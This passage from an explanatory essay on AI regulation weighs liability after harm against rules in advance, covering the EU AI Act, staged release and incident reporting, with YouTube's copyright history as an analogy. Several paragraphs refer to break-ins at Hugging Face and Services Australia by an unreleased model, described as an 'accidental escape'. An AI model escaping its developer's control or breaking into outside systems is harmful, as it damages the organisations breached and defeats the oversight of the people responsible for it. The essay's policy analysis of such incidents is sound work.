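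The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its guidelines treat later versions that the same company develops from that run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a test version comes from the same run as a model already on sale, the Commission can therefore argue that the Act covers both. That argument is much weaker for an entirely new model.

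The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins involved a real company, Hugging Face, but they may not count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody planned them. Read literally, the text could treat a careful field trial more strictly than an accidental escape. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that applying the Act to unreleased models is a complex question because it is product legislation built around placing things on the market. YouTube and Viacom spent seven years disputing a few phrases in section 512, and this question could also take years to settle.

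Competition still rewards companies that move first. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment, in its safety policy since 2023, to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued. Google's executives faced a similar choice in 2006, when they debated relaxing Google Video's copyright reviews as YouTube pulled ahead.

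Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed and its guardrails prevent the behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, "but neither is stopping." In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A company that won't stop alone may stop if its competitors do, but only if someone can verify that they have stopped.

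### The case for waiting until harm occurs

Adam Thierer, a US policy analyst, argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* that companies should by default be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. YouTube is a good example for his case. A regulator in 2005 would probably have required the site to block copyrighted clips, when nobody had yet shown that most owners would choose payment over blocking. Even the 2007 principles, which experienced media companies wrote, made blocking the default. A law modeled on them might have discouraged the arrangement that most owners came to prefer.

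The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches more formally in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability has an advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risks and costs of what they do. It also costs less to run, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike.

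Both points apply to AI. A developer usually understands its model better than a government office does, and most of what people do with chatbots harms nobody. Prior approval would also favor developers with large legal departments.

Shavell identified two conditions that favor rules in advance. One is that the company could not pay for the harm it might cause, as in the pathogen example. The other is that it might never be sued, because victims can't trace the harm or don't know about it. Services Australia learned of its break-in only because OpenAI told it. A person defrauded with a cloned voice usually can't find out who made the software.

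People who favor liability have an answer to the problem of payment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk that when a company causes a smaller accident, courts should also charge it for the disaster it risked. Suppose a model causes $1 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. A court could add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. Weil also favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them.

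This would give companies a reason to prevent catastrophes while they can still pay. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred, and expert witnesses' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000. The plan also works only if outsiders learn of near misses. If they learn of only one in ten, the expected penalty in the example falls from $100 million to $10 million unless courts raise the awards to compensate.

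European law does not yet offer much of this. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, so a government agency or a company like Hugging Face could not. Gori pointed out to Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will. Courts would then have to decide whether an AI company's good intentions were enough, or whether it had to show what it did to contain the model.

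### The case for rules in advance

The difficulty that both sides face is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

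In 2005 YouTube could easily have kept its copyright flag, but lawmakers would not have known to require it. By the time European lawmakers passed Article 17 in 2019, the largest platforms already had their own filters.

Advocates of early rules put more weight on the harm that waiting allows. Lawmakers can learn a lot by waiting when the harm is limited and money can repair it. But if the harm could kill thousands of people, lawmakers would learn too late to save them, and an overly strict rule would be the less serious mistake. The drug law that followed Elixir Sulfanilamide has delayed useful medicines, but few people want to return to selling untested ones.

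Defenders of experimentation reply that this reasoning could justify almost any restriction, because somebody can imagine a disaster for every new technology. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die because a medicine arrived a year too late, and they are even harder to identify than the victims of a reckless launch. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. The EU bases its strictest AI duties partly on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Computation is simple to measure, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it.

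Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. For AI, this favors releasing a model in stages on the developer's own servers, where the company can add a filter or switch the model off. It counts against releasing a powerful model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies, although such releases also let small companies and outside researchers work without a large developer's permission. People on both sides can accept staged release for the most capable models because it doesn't require them to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. They still disagree about who should decide when a model is ready for the next stage.

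Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should say in advance which measures they could require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. He warned that otherwise a company threatened with market restrictions could say it had shut down the model and switched to another. Content ID can recognize a removed clip when someone uploads it again, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a new model has the same dangerous tendency as the old one.

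Prompt accident reporting would help under either approach, because victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about and regulators can't correct a rule if they never hear where it failed. In August 2026, Services Australia could neither repair its portal nor make a claim because it did not know about the breach, which OpenAI's security team had already recorded.
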